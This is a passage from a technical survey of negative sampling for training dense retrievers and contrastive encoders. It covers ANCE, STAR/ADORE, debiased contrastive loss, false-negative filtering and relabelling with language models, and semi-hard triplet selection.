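Used alone, BM25 negatives beat random ones by 3 points in the top 5 but lost by 3 points in the top 100. A model trained only on negatives that share the question's words probably learns too little about the rest of the collection.

Combining the two sources worked much better. Adding one BM25 passage per question to 127 in-batch negatives raised top-5 accuracy from 55.8% to 65.8%. Every question in the batch uses all the BM25 passages as negatives, so the total number of negatives also doubles, but this explains little of the gain. With only 63 negatives, about half of them from BM25, accuracy was still 9 points higher than with 127 in-batch negatives alone. A second BM25 passage per question did not help. *Learning Diverse Document Representations with Deep Query Interactions for Dense Retrieval* (2022) suggests that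 the sources complement each other because in-batch negatives teach a model to tell topics apart, while BM25 negatives teach finer distinctions within a topic.

However, BM25 finds passages that would confuse a keyword search, and a dense retriever makes different mistakes. Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, warn that BM25 can miss passages that are close in meaning but worded differently, and that its negatives can bias a model towards matching words. They also describe a variant that searches with the positive passage instead of the query, to find texts a model could confuse with the answer.

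### Mining with a fixed dense retriever

A trained dense retriever can find passages that are close in meaning to a query. The trainer uses it to encode the collection once, retrieves the nearest passages for every training query, removes the known positives and uses the rest as negatives. Researchers call these negatives static because the model that selects them does not change during training. BM25 negatives are static too.

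Early results on mined hard negatives conflicted. In *RocketQA* (2020), a retriever scored 32.39 on MS MARCO with in-batch negatives but only 26.03 with mined hard negatives that had not been filtered to remove valid matches. But *Condenser* (2021) used its own, stronger retriever to mine negatives for training an ordinary one, which improved on every retrieval task. The paper suggests that some negatives are good for any retriever, and that a more accurate retriever is better at finding them.

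### ANCE: mining with the model in training

*Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (Xiong, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) uses the retriever to find the negatives it is trained on. The method, ANCE, starts from an argument about the gradient norm, which is the length of the gradient vector and measures how strongly one example changes the network.

Let $\theta_t$ be the network's parameters at step $t$, $\theta^*$ the best parameters and $\eta$ the step size. The trainer draws a negative with probability $p$ from $N$ candidates and divides its gradient by $Np$. This keeps the average gradient $\bar g$ the same however the trainer draws negatives. The expected reduction in the squared distance to $\theta^*$ is then

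$$2\eta\,\bar g\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*) \;-\; \eta^2\|\bar g\|^2 \;-\; \eta^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Var}(g)$$

Only the last term, the variance of the sampled gradient $g$, depends on how the trainer draws negatives. This variance is known to be lowest when the probability of drawing a negative is proportional to its gradient norm. Computing this norm for millions of passages would take too much computation, but an existing bound limits it to a multiple of the gradient norm at the network's last layer. For common ranking losses, the last-layer gradient approaches zero as the loss does. Easy negatives have near-zero loss and therefore almost no gradient, so drawing mostly easy ones leads to high variance and slow progress.

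Xiong and colleagues measured gradient norms because the bound doesn't prove that hard negatives have large gradients. Negatives mined from the whole collection had gradient norms orders of magnitude larger than those of in-batch negatives, whose loss was close to zero.

ANCE finds these negatives as follows:

1. The trainer warms up the retriever on BM25 negatives. (For question answering, Xiong and colleagues started from Karpukhin and colleagues' trained model instead.)
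2. The retriever encodes the whole collection, and the trainer builds a search index from the embeddings.
3. For each training query, the trainer retrieves the 200 nearest passages, removes the known positives and draws one of the others at random as the negative.
4. While training continues, a second set of GPUs encodes the collection again with a recent copy of the retriever.
5. The new index replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats every 10,000 batches.

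Encoding took 10 hours on one GPU, while building the index took 10 seconds. Xiong and colleagues therefore used half their GPUs for encoding and half for training.

The next table compares retrievers that differ only in their negatives. MRR@10 is one divided by the rank of the first relevant result, or zero if none is in the top ten, averaged over queries. NDCG@10 also scores the top ten but takes all the relevant results into account. Both have a maximum of 1.

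| Negatives | MRR@10, MS MARCO passages | NDCG@10, web documents |
|---|---|---|
| Random, in-batch | 0.261 | 0.543 |
| Hardest in the batch | 0.256 | 0.542 |
| BM25 | 0.299 | 0.529 |
| BM25 and random, in equal numbers | 0.311 | 0.557 |
| ANCE | 0.330 | 0.615 |

Choosing the hardest negatives in the batch was no better than choosing at random, because none of the in-batch negatives was among the 100 passages that the model scored highest for the query. The overlap with these 100 passages was 15% for BM25 negatives. For ANCE negatives, it rose from 63% to 100% as training converged. Xiong and colleagues also retrained a commercial search engine's dense retriever with ANCE and report relative gains of 14% to 18% on collections of 250 million and 8 billion documents.

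### What goes wrong when negatives are stale

Training lowers the scores of only the passages listed as negatives. Suppose the list for the pledge query contains the Bowman passage. After some training, the retriever ranks it far down, and a passage about schools reciting the pledge moves up in its place. That passage is not on the list, so the loss does not penalize its high rank.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2021) describe the worst case in *Optimizing Dense Retrieval Model Training with Hard Negatives*. With a static list of negatives, a loss of zero means only that the positive ranks above every passage on the list. If the highest-ranked of them has dropped to rank 50,000, the positive may be as low as rank 49,999. If the list always contains the model's current top-ranked negatives, a loss of zero means the positives rank at the top.

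They then tested how far this happens in practice. They started from a retriever trained on BM25 negatives and renewed the list every 5,000 steps. The retriever soon ranked the listed passages very low. Its accuracy rose and fell with the renewal cycle, and most of the time it was well below that of a retriever trained on random negatives. When they retrieved the negatives again at every step, accuracy rose steadily.

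Even a new list overlapped by less than 70% with the hardest negatives at that step. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so changes the ranking a little each time.

Xiong and colleagues also observed fluctuations when they refreshed the index rarely or used a high learning rate, both of which let the model change more between refreshes. The effect on final accuracy was less clear. With other settings equal, refreshing every 5,000 steps gave an NDCG@10 of 0.60 on documents, and every 20,000 steps gave 0.59. Doubling the learning rate lowered MRR@10 on passages from 0.33 to 0.29, though a higher learning rate can also lower accuracy for other reasons. They tried only a few settings because each run took a lot of computation.

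### STAR and ADORE

Zhan and colleagues proposed two cheaper remedies. STAR keeps a static list but limits the damage when it becomes stale. A warmed-up retriever mines the list once, and the loss combines the listed negatives with random ones:

$$L = L_{\text{static}} + \alpha L_{\text{random}}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \ll 1$$

$L_{\text{static}}$ makes up most of the loss while the listed passages are still hard, but it shrinks once they become easy, and the random negatives then contribute most of the loss. The random negatives add little computation because STAR reuses the other passages in the batch.

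ADORE keeps negatives from becoming stale by freezing the passage encoder and training only the query encoder, so the index stays correct throughout. At each step, it encodes the queries, searches the index and trains on the current top 200 passages. It also weights each pair by how much the ranking measure would change if the positive and the negative swapped places. But the passage embeddings can't improve, so ADORE needs a good passage encoder from another method, such as STAR.

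The table shows results on MS MARCO passages. An error is an irrelevant passage ranked above the relevant one, and the numbers are averages per query. The third column counts only errors involving the 200 highest-ranked negatives.

| Training | MRR@10 | Errors in the top 200 | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random negatives | 0.301 | 39.3 | 659 |
| BM25 negatives | 0.309 | 46.4 | 2,432 |
| BM25 negatives, then ADORE | 0.329 | 40.0 | 1,840 |
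| ANCE | 0.338 | 37.3 | 1,448 |
| STAR | 0.340 | 35.8 | 1,128 |
| STAR, then ADORE | 0.347 | 34.4 | 1,037 |

STAR matched ANCE on passages and beat it on whole documents, with an MRR@100 of 0.390 against 0.377. It took 33 hours on one GPU, while ANCE took 645 hours on four. ADORE needed another 4 hours on four GPUs. A static list of negatives can therefore work well when combined with random negatives, though continually updated negatives still help somewhat.

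Zhan and colleagues also dispute Xiong and colleagues' explanation that hard negatives help by speeding up training towards the same goal. If that were all they did, random negatives should not do better on any measure once training has converged. Yet random negatives produced the fewest total errors of the methods that train both encoders. In the model trained with random negatives, 0.2% of queries accounted for 60% of all errors, so a loss that counts every error equally depends mostly on a few queries that the model has little chance of ranking well. Hard negatives reduce errors near the top of the ranking, in line with what Shi and colleagues later proved for recommendation.

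One of Xiong and colleagues' results supports this objection. A retriever trained on BM25 negatives scored 0.299, but one trained on BM25 negatives and then on random ones scored 0.280. ANCE also omits the division by $Np$ and never draws passages from outside the top 200, so it optimises a different average from the one in the derivation. Vanishing gradients can still explain why training on random negatives stalls, but the choice of negatives also changes what the retriever learns to do well.

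### How current embedding models mine negatives

Many recent teams again use a fixed retriever to find hard negatives, usually a large model that someone else trained, which they call the teacher. *NV-Embed* (2024) used E5-mistral-7b-instruct as its teacher and rejected any candidate whose score exceeded 95% of the positive's, to remove likely false negatives. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* follows this recipe with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which retrieves images of document pages, applies the same 95% limit with an in-house teacher of 3 billion parameters. Because the teacher does not change, the team can mine negatives once, before training.

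Some teams find negatives with their own models. *MoganColBERT-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish retriever, took the top 100 passages from its developers' earlier encoder, skipped the first ten and dropped any with a similarity above 0.95. It also excluded passages cut from the same document as the positive, because these score highly without being true negatives.

The number of mined negatives per query is small. *MoganColBERT-TR* and *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) use seven, and *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (2025) uses ten for Nomic Embed v2. Google's *Gemini Embedding* (2025) and *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) add at most one to the in-batch negatives. *Breaking the Modality Barrier* (2025), which trains on images and text, found that eight hard negatives worked better than four, but accuracy gradually fell with more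 than eight because the additional ones were easier.

Teams disagree more about in-batch negatives. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* uses them for retrieval but not for classification, where two items in a batch often belong to the same class. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) uses them in the first stage of training, then switches to fixed groups of eight candidates, with hard negatives from a set range of ranks. *HiNS* (2026), which retrieves memories from past conversations, doesn't use them. It gives each query 15 negatives, of which about 30% come from the same conversation and topic but a different speaker, 30% from another topic in the same conversation, and 40% from other conversations.

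A few recent systems do update their negatives during training:

- *Conan-Embedding-v2* (2025) checks the score of each negative, which the loss computes anyway. If the negative has become easy, the trainer replaces it at the next step with another from a pool of candidates. This avoids encoding the whole collection again.
- *MindLoom* (2026), a system for generating reasoning problems, follows ANCE and rebuilds its index after a fixed number of steps.
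- *Omni-Embed-Mini* (2026), which adds other media to a text model, mines with the model in training about ten times per pass through the data for text and five times for other media. Its text encoder is frozen, so the text index never becomes stale, as in ADORE.

Fixed teachers work even though Zhan and colleagues' results seem to favor updating negatives this way. One reason may be that fine-tuning is often short. Nomic Embed v2 and the models in *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* are fine-tuned for only one pass over their data, so training has little chance to push the same negatives down repeatedly. A strong teacher may also find passages that are hard for most retrievers, as *Condenser* suggested.

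*UniNote*'s (2026) ablation is harder to interpret than Karpukhin and colleagues' table. *UniNote* reports a substantial gain from replacing random negatives with mined ones, but the same comparison also introduced soft supervision, so we can't credit the gain to mining alone.

*CA-HNM* (Lê, Abel and Laforge, 2026) reports a more controlled test, with ten training runs for each combination of two educational datasets, two encoders and two losses. It compared random negatives with mined negatives, which were the initial dense retriever's highest-ranked results, with no score limit. Random negatives gave the higher average NDCG@10 in six of the eight combinations. In one of those six, the score was 0.393 with random negatives and 0.176 with mined ones.

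The datasets are small, and one has only 32 development queries. That dataset marks at most 100 documents per query as relevant and leaves the rest unjudged, so some of the highest-ranked "negatives" are probably valid matches. The lists of negatives also stayed the same over three passes through the data. The experiment can't separate these two causes, but it shows that taking the top results of a dense retriever without further checks can be worse than not mining at all.

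## False negatives: how they arise and how they are corrected

False negatives occur even without mining, because random draws from unlabelled data include items that match the anchor. *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (Chuang, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) calls this error sampling bias. Its size depends on the class prior ρ, the probability that a randomly drawn negative is actually a positive. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so ρ is 0.1, and about 51 of 510 random negatives belong to the anchor's own class. Classification accuracy was clearly higher when Chuang and colleagues used the labels to draw negatives only from other classes.

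False negatives do more harm than their 10% share of the negatives suggests, because InfoNCE weights each negative by $e^{s/\tau}$. Suppose that, for a photo of a dog, this weight is 12 for every other dog and 2 for every photo of something else. Ten random negatives include one dog on average. In that case the weights total 30, so the dog receives 40% of the push away from the original photo. An untrained encoder would give all ten photos about the same weight, and the dog would receive about 10%. The bias therefore grows as the encoder learns to recognise dogs.

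### The debiased contrastive loss

Chuang and colleagues correct the bias without finding out which negatives are false. They start from the fact that the whole collection is a mixture of the anchor's class and everything else:

$$p(x') = \rho\, p^+(x') + (1-\rho)\, p^-(x')$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of all items, $p^+$ that of items in the anchor's class and $p^-$ that of true negatives. Averages over these distributions mix in the same proportions. If $A$, $A^+$ and $A^-$ are the average values of $e^{s/\tau}$ for all items, for positives and for true negatives, then

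$$A = \rho A^+ + (1-\rho)A^- \quad\text{and so}\quad A^- = \frac{A-\rho A^+}{1-\rho}$$

The trainer can estimate every term on the right side of the formula. Random negatives give $A$, known positives give $A^+$, and the trainer either estimates ρ or tries several values. In the dog example, $A$ is 3, $A^+$ is 12 and ρ is 0.1, so the formula gives (3 − 1.2)/0.9 = 2, which is the weight of a true negative.

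The debiased loss puts this estimate in the place of the ordinary sum over $K$ negatives:

$$L_{\text{debiased}} = -\log\frac{e^{s_0/\tau}}{e^{s_0/\tau} + K\max\left(A^-,\; e^{-1/\tau}\right)}$$

With ten negatives and a positive of weight 12, the ordinary loss gives the positive a probability of 12/42, or 0.29. The debiased loss gives it 12/32, or 0.375, the same probability it would have if all ten negatives were true negatives. The maximum in the formula keeps the loss from breaking down when the estimate of $A^-$ is negative. Cosine similarity can't fall below −1, so the true value of $A^-$ is never smaller than $e^{-1/\tau}$.

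Subtracting averages inside the logarithm is an approximation. An exact correction would sum a term for every possible number of false negatives among the $K$ and need at least $K$ positives per anchor. Chuang and colleagues instead take the limit of infinitely many negatives, where the sum becomes an average. They prove that the error from using finite samples shrinks with the square root of the number of negatives and of positives. At a temperature of 1, with ρ = 0.1 and 510 negatives, their bound on the error is 0.28 from the negatives plus 0.62 from estimating $A^+$ with one positive.

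The gradient shows that the correction strengthens the pull on the positive, which on average compensates for the false negative. The dog among the negatives still receives 40% of the push, and the push on it rises from 0.29/τ to 0.42/τ. But the pull on the positive, which is also a dog, rises more, from 0.71/τ to 1.04/τ. The net attraction towards dogs is therefore 0.625/τ, exactly what ten true negatives would have produced.

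### Tests on images, sentences and control tasks

Chuang and colleagues first applied the loss to Chen and colleagues' two-crop method with the usual single positive, and accuracy on STL10 rose by 4.26 percentage points. Increasing ρ, which strengthens the correction, gradually improved accuracy on both STL10 and CIFAR-10. Adding one more positive per anchor noticeably raised accuracy on STL10, consistent with the error bound. With more than one positive, 400 passes through the data gave better results than 600 with the ordinary loss.

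The gain was smaller on ImageNet100, where a random negative belongs to the anchor's class only 1% of the time. Accuracy was 73.58% with the ordinary loss, 73.86% with ρ set to 0.005, and 74.6% with ρ set to 0.01, the true value.

For sentence embeddings, the correction improved results on four of six classification tasks. At ρ = 0.01, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 82.9% on product reviews and from 73.6% to 74.7% on paraphrase recognition. It fell from 76.8% to 76.2% on film reviews and from 89.8% to 89.1% on question classification. This test uses neighbouring sentences as positives, and it isn't obvious what the "class" of a sentence would be, so any value of ρ is a guess.

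Chuang and colleagues also report consistent gains on six simulated control tasks, in which a program learns from images to move a robot or balance a pole. This evidence is weaker because they ran each setting three times and most of the differences are within the spread between runs. On a target-reaching task, the ordinary loss scored 918 and the five debiased settings scored between 754 and 927.

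### When the debiased loss corrects too much or too little

The derivation assumes that all classes are equally common, so that one value of ρ suits every anchor. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) points out this limitation and adapts the correction to each example. Using a single value can cause large errors when classes are unequal. Suppose that dogs make up 30% of a collection and otters 1%, with the same weights of 12 and 2 as before. At ρ = 0.1, the formula estimates the average weight of a true negative as 4.2 for a dog and 1.0 for an otter, but the correct value is 2 for both. Chuang and colleagues report that their loss also improved results on datasets with unequal classes, so the assumption doesn't have to hold exactly.

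The formula's second assumption is that the positive is a typical member of the anchor's class. Without labels, the trainer has only another crop of the same photo, and two crops of one dog usually resemble each other more than two different dogs do. If other dogs have a weight of only 8 while the crop has 12, the overall average is 2.6 and the formula gives 1.56 instead of 2, so the loss underestimates the true negatives.

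This overcorrection is worse at low temperatures. At τ = 0.5, the setting in Chuang and colleagues' image tests, a crop with similarity 0.9 has a weight of about 6, and the formula subtracts a tenth of that. At τ = 0.1, the same crop has a weight of about 8,100, and the formula subtracts 810. A negative with similarity 0.5 has a weight of only 148, so the estimate will often fall below zero, and the loss will replace it with a fixed minimum. The negatives then have no influence on the gradient for that anchor.

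### Why hard sampling increases the bias

Robinson and colleagues' hard sampler, which an earlier section describes, favours items similar to the anchor, and the items most similar to a dog are other dogs. At κ = 1, it draws each item in proportion to $e^{s/\tau}$. With weights of 12 and 2, the proportion of false negatives it draws is

$$\frac{0.1\times 12}{0.1\times 12 + 0.9\times 2} = 40\%$$

compared with 10% for random draws. The loss then applies its own weights of 12 and 2 to the items drawn, so false negatives receive 80% of the push. At κ = 2 they receive 96%.

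Like Chuang and colleagues, Robinson and colleagues offset this by subtracting an estimate of the positives' contribution. But Robinson's formula keeps ρ at its original value, even though the sampler has changed the share of positives. In the example at κ = 1, the average weight of the sampled items is 6. Subtracting the original 10% share of positives gives (6 − 1.2)/0.9, or 5.3, whereas subtracting the actual 40% share gives the correct value, (6 − 4.8)/0.6, or 2. The correction is exact at κ = 0 and becomes too weak as κ grows.

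Robinson and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in accuracy at high κ to using crops in place of true positives, since accuracy kept rising with κ when they drew positives by class label. But by the calculation above, even true positives don't fully repair the correction, which complicates this explanation. Positives drawn by label may have helped in another way, by pulling different dogs together directly and so counteracting the push on the false negatives.

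Robinson and colleagues also tested whether hard sampling needs the correction at all. They trained four encoders on STL10, with random or hard negatives and with or without the correction:

| Negatives | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Lowest accuracy | Higher |
| Hard | Higher, about equal to random negatives with the correction | Highest |

Hard sampling and the correction seem to contribute separately. In the main STL10 experiment, the correction accounted for about 4 of the 7.3 points gained. Hard sampling without the correction also beat random negatives, so on this dataset the benefit of harder negatives outweighed the harm from the extra false negatives.

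Of the four encoders, the one trained using hard sampling with the correction gave pairs of photos from different classes much lower similarities than the others did. Ordinary training gave pairs from the same class higher similarities. Robinson and colleagues argue that the overlap between the two groups' similarities matters most, because a classifier can't separate pairs whose similarities fall in the same range. Their method reduced this overlap.

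In their experiments on sentences, Robinson and colleagues could not combine hard sampling with the false-negative correction, because setting ρ above zero during hard sampling caused numerical problems. The weak text results in the earlier section therefore come from hard sampling without the correction.

### Why retrieval needs a different approach

A class prior is of little use in text retrieval. If 100 of MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages answer a query, a randomly drawn passage is a valid match about once in 88,000 draws, so there is almost no bias to correct. Mined passages are much more likely to be valid. For 100 MS MARCO questions, *RocketQA* examined top-ranked passages that had no positive label and classified about 70% of them as "positives or highly relevant". This may overstate the number of false negatives, since a highly relevant passage doesn't necessarily answer the question.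 Even so, the probability that a "negative" is valid can range from almost zero to more than half, depending on where in the ranking the trainer finds it.

False negatives arise mainly because labelling is sparse. MS MARCO questions have an average of only 1.1 labelled positives each. A good retriever will also rank unlabelled answers near the top, where trainers look for hard negatives, so trainers try to judge each mined passage separately.

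The simplest rule is to reject any passage that contains the answer, as Karpukhin and colleagues did with their BM25 negatives. For the pledge query, this rule would remove the false negative because that passage contains the year 1942. The rule works when the answer is a name or date, but as *RocketQA* notes, it doesn't work for questions that need a longer explanation.

### RocketQA's cross-encoder filter

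*RocketQA* uses a cross-encoder to filter out likely false negatives. A retriever encodes the query and the passage separately, whereas a cross-encoder processes them together and outputs one relevance score. This makes it more accurate, because it can compare individual words in the two texts. It can't encode passages in advance, so running it on millions of them for every query would take far too long, but filtering only requires it to score the few that a retriever has already found.

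The procedure has four steps:

1. The trainer trains a retriever on random negatives, which it shares between GPUs so that each question has more of them.
2. The trainer trains a cross-encoder, with labelled positives and with negatives drawn at random from the retriever's top 1,000 passages.
3. The cross-encoder scores the retriever's top passages, and only those with a score below 0.1 become hard negatives for a second retriever.
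4. The cross-encoder labels passages for 1.7 million new questions, with scores above 0.9 as positives and below 0.1 as negatives, and the trainer adds these to the training data.

In a manual check, more than 90% of the labels the cross-encoder assigned this way were correct. The table shows the effect on MS MARCO, with MRR@10 multiplied by 100.

| Training | MRR@10 |
|---|---|
| Random negatives shared between GPUs | 33.32 |
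| Hard negatives, unfiltered | 26.03 |
| Hard negatives, filtered | 36.38 |
| Filtered, with additional questions | 37.02 |

The filter turned a loss of 7 points into a gain of 3. For the question "How many kilohertz in a megahertz", it removed the second-ranked passage, which explains that kilo means a thousand and mega a million, and converts 0.005 megahertz to 5 kilohertz. A passage about the speed of computer processors, ranked 14th, served as a negative instead.

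The false negatives probably don't explain the whole drop to 26.03. Xiong and colleagues' ANCE also mined negatives from MS MARCO without a filter, and it improved accuracy. ANCE drew its negatives from the whole top 200, and the filter in *RocketQA* removed the most passages at the very top of the ranking, so ANCE may have used fewer false negatives. ANCE also refreshed its negatives during training, while *RocketQA* used a static list.

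The filter depends on the cross-encoder's confident predictions being correct, but the cross-encoder is itself trained on negatives from an unfiltered ranking, some of which are false. Drawing these negatives from 1,000 passages makes false ones rarer but does not eliminate them. The threshold of 0.1 also discards every passage with an intermediate score, probably including some of the most instructive true negatives.

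### Choosing negatives by their score relative to the positive

Cheaper methods use scores that the trainer already has from mining. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *SimANS*, choose negatives that score about as high as the positive. Among a query's top-ranked candidates, the probability of drawing passage $d_i$ is

$$p_i \propto \exp\left(-a\,(s_i - s_0 - b)^2\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the candidate's score and $s_0$ is the positive's. The setting $a$ determines how narrowly the sampler focuses, and $b$ moves the peak above or below the positive's score. For example, take a positive at 0.80 and candidates at 0.95, 0.78 and 0.50. With $a = 50$ and $b = 0$, the sampler draws them with probabilities of 25%, 74% and 1%. Robinson and colleagues' sampler would favour the candidate at 0.95 instead.

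*SimANS* rarely draws passages that score far below the positive, because they are too easy, or far above it, because the positive is supposed to be a good answer and anything scoring much higher is suspect. But a second valid answer will often score about the same as the first, and at $b = 0$ *SimANS* draws passages with such scores most often. A negative $b$ reduces the risk of drawing false negatives by moving the peak of the sampling distribution below the positive's score.

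Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues (2024), in *NV-Retriever*, avoid passages near the positive altogether. Theirs is the 95% limit that *NV-Embed* uses:

$$s_i < 0.95 \times s_0$$

The trainer takes the highest-scoring passages below this limit as negatives. If the positive scores 0.80, the limit is 0.76, so the method rejects the passage at 0.78, which *SimANS* was most likely to sample, and accepts one at 0.75. The scores come from a fixed teacher, and Moreira and colleagues found that stronger teachers produce better training data.

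*Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* tested the limit with several teachers. With Arctic Embed Large as the teacher, a limit of 95% raised the average score by 2.33 points compared with using no limit, and limits between 95% and 98% gave similar results. Applying the same rule to a dataset that already included mined negatives raised NDCG@10 by 1 point on BEIR, a collection of retrieval tests from many fields. A trainer can therefore clean existing data without mining again.

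The limit works only if the teacher scores nearly all valid matches above 95% of the positive's score, and Thakur and colleagues object that this does not account for differences between examples. If the labelled positive repeats the query word for word, the teacher may score it 0.95, which sets the limit at about 0.90. Another correct answer in different words may score 0.85 and would then be used as a negative. If the teacher instead scores a valid but unusual positive at only 0.50, the limit falls to 0.475 and excludes most of the hard negatives.

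The same percentage is also stricter for some teachers than for others. If a teacher's similarities range from 0 to 0.8, a 5% margin below the highest score covers a twentieth of the range. If they range from 0.7 to 0.9, it covers more than a fifth. A threshold tuned on one teacher may need adjusting for another.

### Relabelling negatives with language models

Filtering out false negatives discards valid answers that would be useful training data. Thakur and colleagues instead use language models to find false negatives and relabel them as positives. They started with 1.6 million training examples from 15 retrieval datasets and first tested which datasets helped. Removing eight of them raised an encoder's average NDCG@10 from 0.519 to 0.529 and left 680,000 examples.

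Thakur and colleagues used two models to limit the cost. GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper one, received each query with its positives and up to 25 hard negatives, and looked for labeled negatives that were relevant to the query. GPT-4o then checked only the examples that GPT-4o-mini had flagged. The table shows the number of examples in which each model found at least one false negative. The researchers did not relabel the seventh dataset, ArguAna, because its task is to find counter-arguments.

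| Dataset | Examples | Flagged by GPT-4o-mini | Confirmed by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 485,823 | 81% | 67% |
| HotpotQA | 84,516 | 13% | 6% |
| Natural Questions | 58,568 | 55% | 33% |
| FEVER | 29,096 | 27% | 12% |
| SciDocsRR | 12,655 | 16% | 3% |
| FiQA-2018 | 5,500 | 66% | 33% |

(The MS MARCO figure is 56% in the paper's text, but the paper's counts come to 67%.) These are percentages of queries, so they aren't directly comparable to the 70% of passages in *RocketQA*. Of the examples with a false negative, 58% had only one and 19% had two. With about 25 negatives per query, perhaps one MS MARCO negative in twenty was false.

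Thakur and colleagues compared three ways of using these judgments: deleting the whole example, deleting only the false negatives, and relabelling the false negatives as positives. The relabelling method dropped any example with more than seven false negatives, because the query was probably ambiguous. The researchers then trained E5, an encoder with 110 million parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion, on each version of the data. AIR-Bench is a second set of tests, with questions written by a language model. The scores are average NDCG@10.

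| Training data | E5, BEIR | E5, AIR-Bench | Qwen2.5-7B, BEIR | Qwen2.5-7B, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.508 | 0.368 | 0.504 | 0.348 |
| Whole examples deleted | 0.506 | 0.364 | Not tested | Not tested |
| False negatives deleted | 0.511 | 0.374 | 0.502 | 0.348 |
| False negatives relabelled | 0.515 | 0.386 | 0.518 | 0.365 |

Relabelling gave the best average in every column. On the seven BEIR datasets with no counterpart in the training data, it raised E5's average from 0.425 to 0.445.

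Deleting the false negatives helped E5 only slightly and did not help Qwen2.5-7B. Deletion should have produced most of the gain if the main problem were that false negatives push valid answers away. Much of the benefit instead seems to come from the additional positives, which show the model more than one way to answer a query. Filtering added 10 points in *RocketQA*, but the passages there came from the top of a ranking, where most unlabelled passages were relevant, so the harm from false negatives evidently depends on how many there are.

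Relabelled data also improves rerankers, which are cross-encoders that re-sort a retriever's results. One reranker's score on BEIR rose from 0.575 to 0.583. This gain is smaller than the retrievers' gains, so cross-encoders may be more robust to false negatives, though they are still affected. Thakur and colleagues also tested whether six existing rerankers could find the false negatives that GPT-4o had identified. The best one for each dataset ranked 88% of them at the top on SciDocsRR, but only 64% on HotpotQA and 53% on FiQA-2018. The researchers suspect that the rerankers learned from these same mislabelled datasets.

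### How reliable are the new labels?

To check the language models, three people judged 670 pairs of a query and a hard negative without seeing the models' answers. Agreement with the human judges, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.39 for GPT-4o, so both models often disagreed with them. Relabelling with both models still improved E5 more than relabelling with only GPT-4o-mini, which agreed less with the judges.

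Some of the errors are plain. For a question asking whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is a food magazine, GPT-4o accepted a passage about *Food & Wine*, a food magazine that the question didn't mention. In other cases, the original positive was wrong. A question asked when the premier professional ice hockey league was established, and the labelled positive gave 1997, the year in which one of its teams was founded. The supposed negative gave the correct year, 1917. Thakur and colleagues did not check the positives because they trusted the human labels. Many MS MARCO queries, such as "name meaning yin and yang", are so general that several passages answer them in different ways. (Raters can also disagree about preference pairs, which a later section covers.)

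Choi and colleagues require more evidence for each decision. Their method, *ARHN*, uses open language models, which avoids the cost of a commercial service. In the first stage, the model copies a passage's answer to the query word for word, or reports that there is none. Requiring an exact copy makes it harder for the model to invent an answer. In the second stage, the model ranks all the copied answers, including the one from the labelled positive, by how directly they answer the query. Three rules then decide what happens to each negative:

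- If its answer ranks above the positive's, it becomes a positive.
- If it has an answer that ranks below the positive's, the trainer removes it.
- If it has no answer, it remains a hard negative.

Suppose A is the positive and B, C and D are the negatives, and the model ranks B first, A second and C third, and finds no answer in D. B then becomes a second positive, C is removed, and only D remains as a negative. Choi and colleagues report that relabelling and removal together gave better results on BEIR than either did alone. Thakur and colleagues found little benefit from removal alone, but they removed only passages that the model judged relevant, while *ARHN* also removes partial answers.

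The second rule may remove some useful negatives. The first stage accepts partial answers and supporting evidence, so for the pledge query it might copy a sentence saying that Congress added "under God" in 1954, which is the date of the wrong event. The passage would rank below the positive and be removed, even though a retriever needs passages like it to learn the difference between adopting the pledge and changing it.

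*ARHN* also depends on the original positive being correct. Its instructions require the model to rank any answer that contradicts the positive below the positive. In the ice hockey example, the passage with the correct year would therefore rank below the incorrect positive, which gives 1997. The method would then remove the correct answer from the training data and keep the 1997 passage as the positive.

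## When the hardest negatives make training fail

Hard negatives can make training fail even when every label is correct. Schroff and colleagues found that giving each anchor its hardest negative early in training could make their face-recognition network collapse, meaning that it gave every photo the same embedding and so couldn't tell any two people apart.

### Collapse to a single point

Collapse can happen because it lowers the loss. Suppose the positive lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from the anchor and the hardest negative at 0.3. With a margin of 0.2, the triplet loss is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.4. If the network moves all its embeddings to one point, both distances become zero and the loss falls to the margin, 0.2, although the network has learned nothing about faces.

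More generally, if the network multiplies all squared distances by a factor $c$, the loss becomes

$$c\,(d_p - d_n) + \alpha$$

where $d_p$ and $d_n$ are the squared distances to the positive and the negative. Shrinking $c$ lowers the loss whenever the negative is closer than the positive. Early in training, the hardest negative usually is closer. Schroff and colleagues' batches held about 1,800 faces, with about 40 of each person, so an anchor had far more negatives than positives, and an untrained network will place some of them very near it.

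A good embedding would have an even lower loss, zero. But once all the embeddings coincide, the gradient of every squared distance is zero, so training can't separate them.

### Semi-hard selection

Schroff and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing negatives that are farther away than the positive but still inside the margin. They called these semi-hard. *Shadow loss* (2023) writes the rule as a double inequality:

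$$\|f(x^a)-f(x^p)\|^2 < \|f(x^a)-f(x^n)\|^2 < \|f(x^a)-f(x^p)\|^2 + \alpha$$

If the positive is at a distance of 0.5 from the anchor and the margin is 0.2, a semi-hard negative must lie between 0.5 and 0.7. Of four candidates at 0.3, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.9, the middle two qualify, with losses of 0.15 and 0.05. The candidate at 0.9 is too easy to produce any loss, and the one at 0.3 is too hard. A semi-hard negative's loss is always below the margin, so collapsing all embeddings to a point would raise the loss, because it would then equal the margin.

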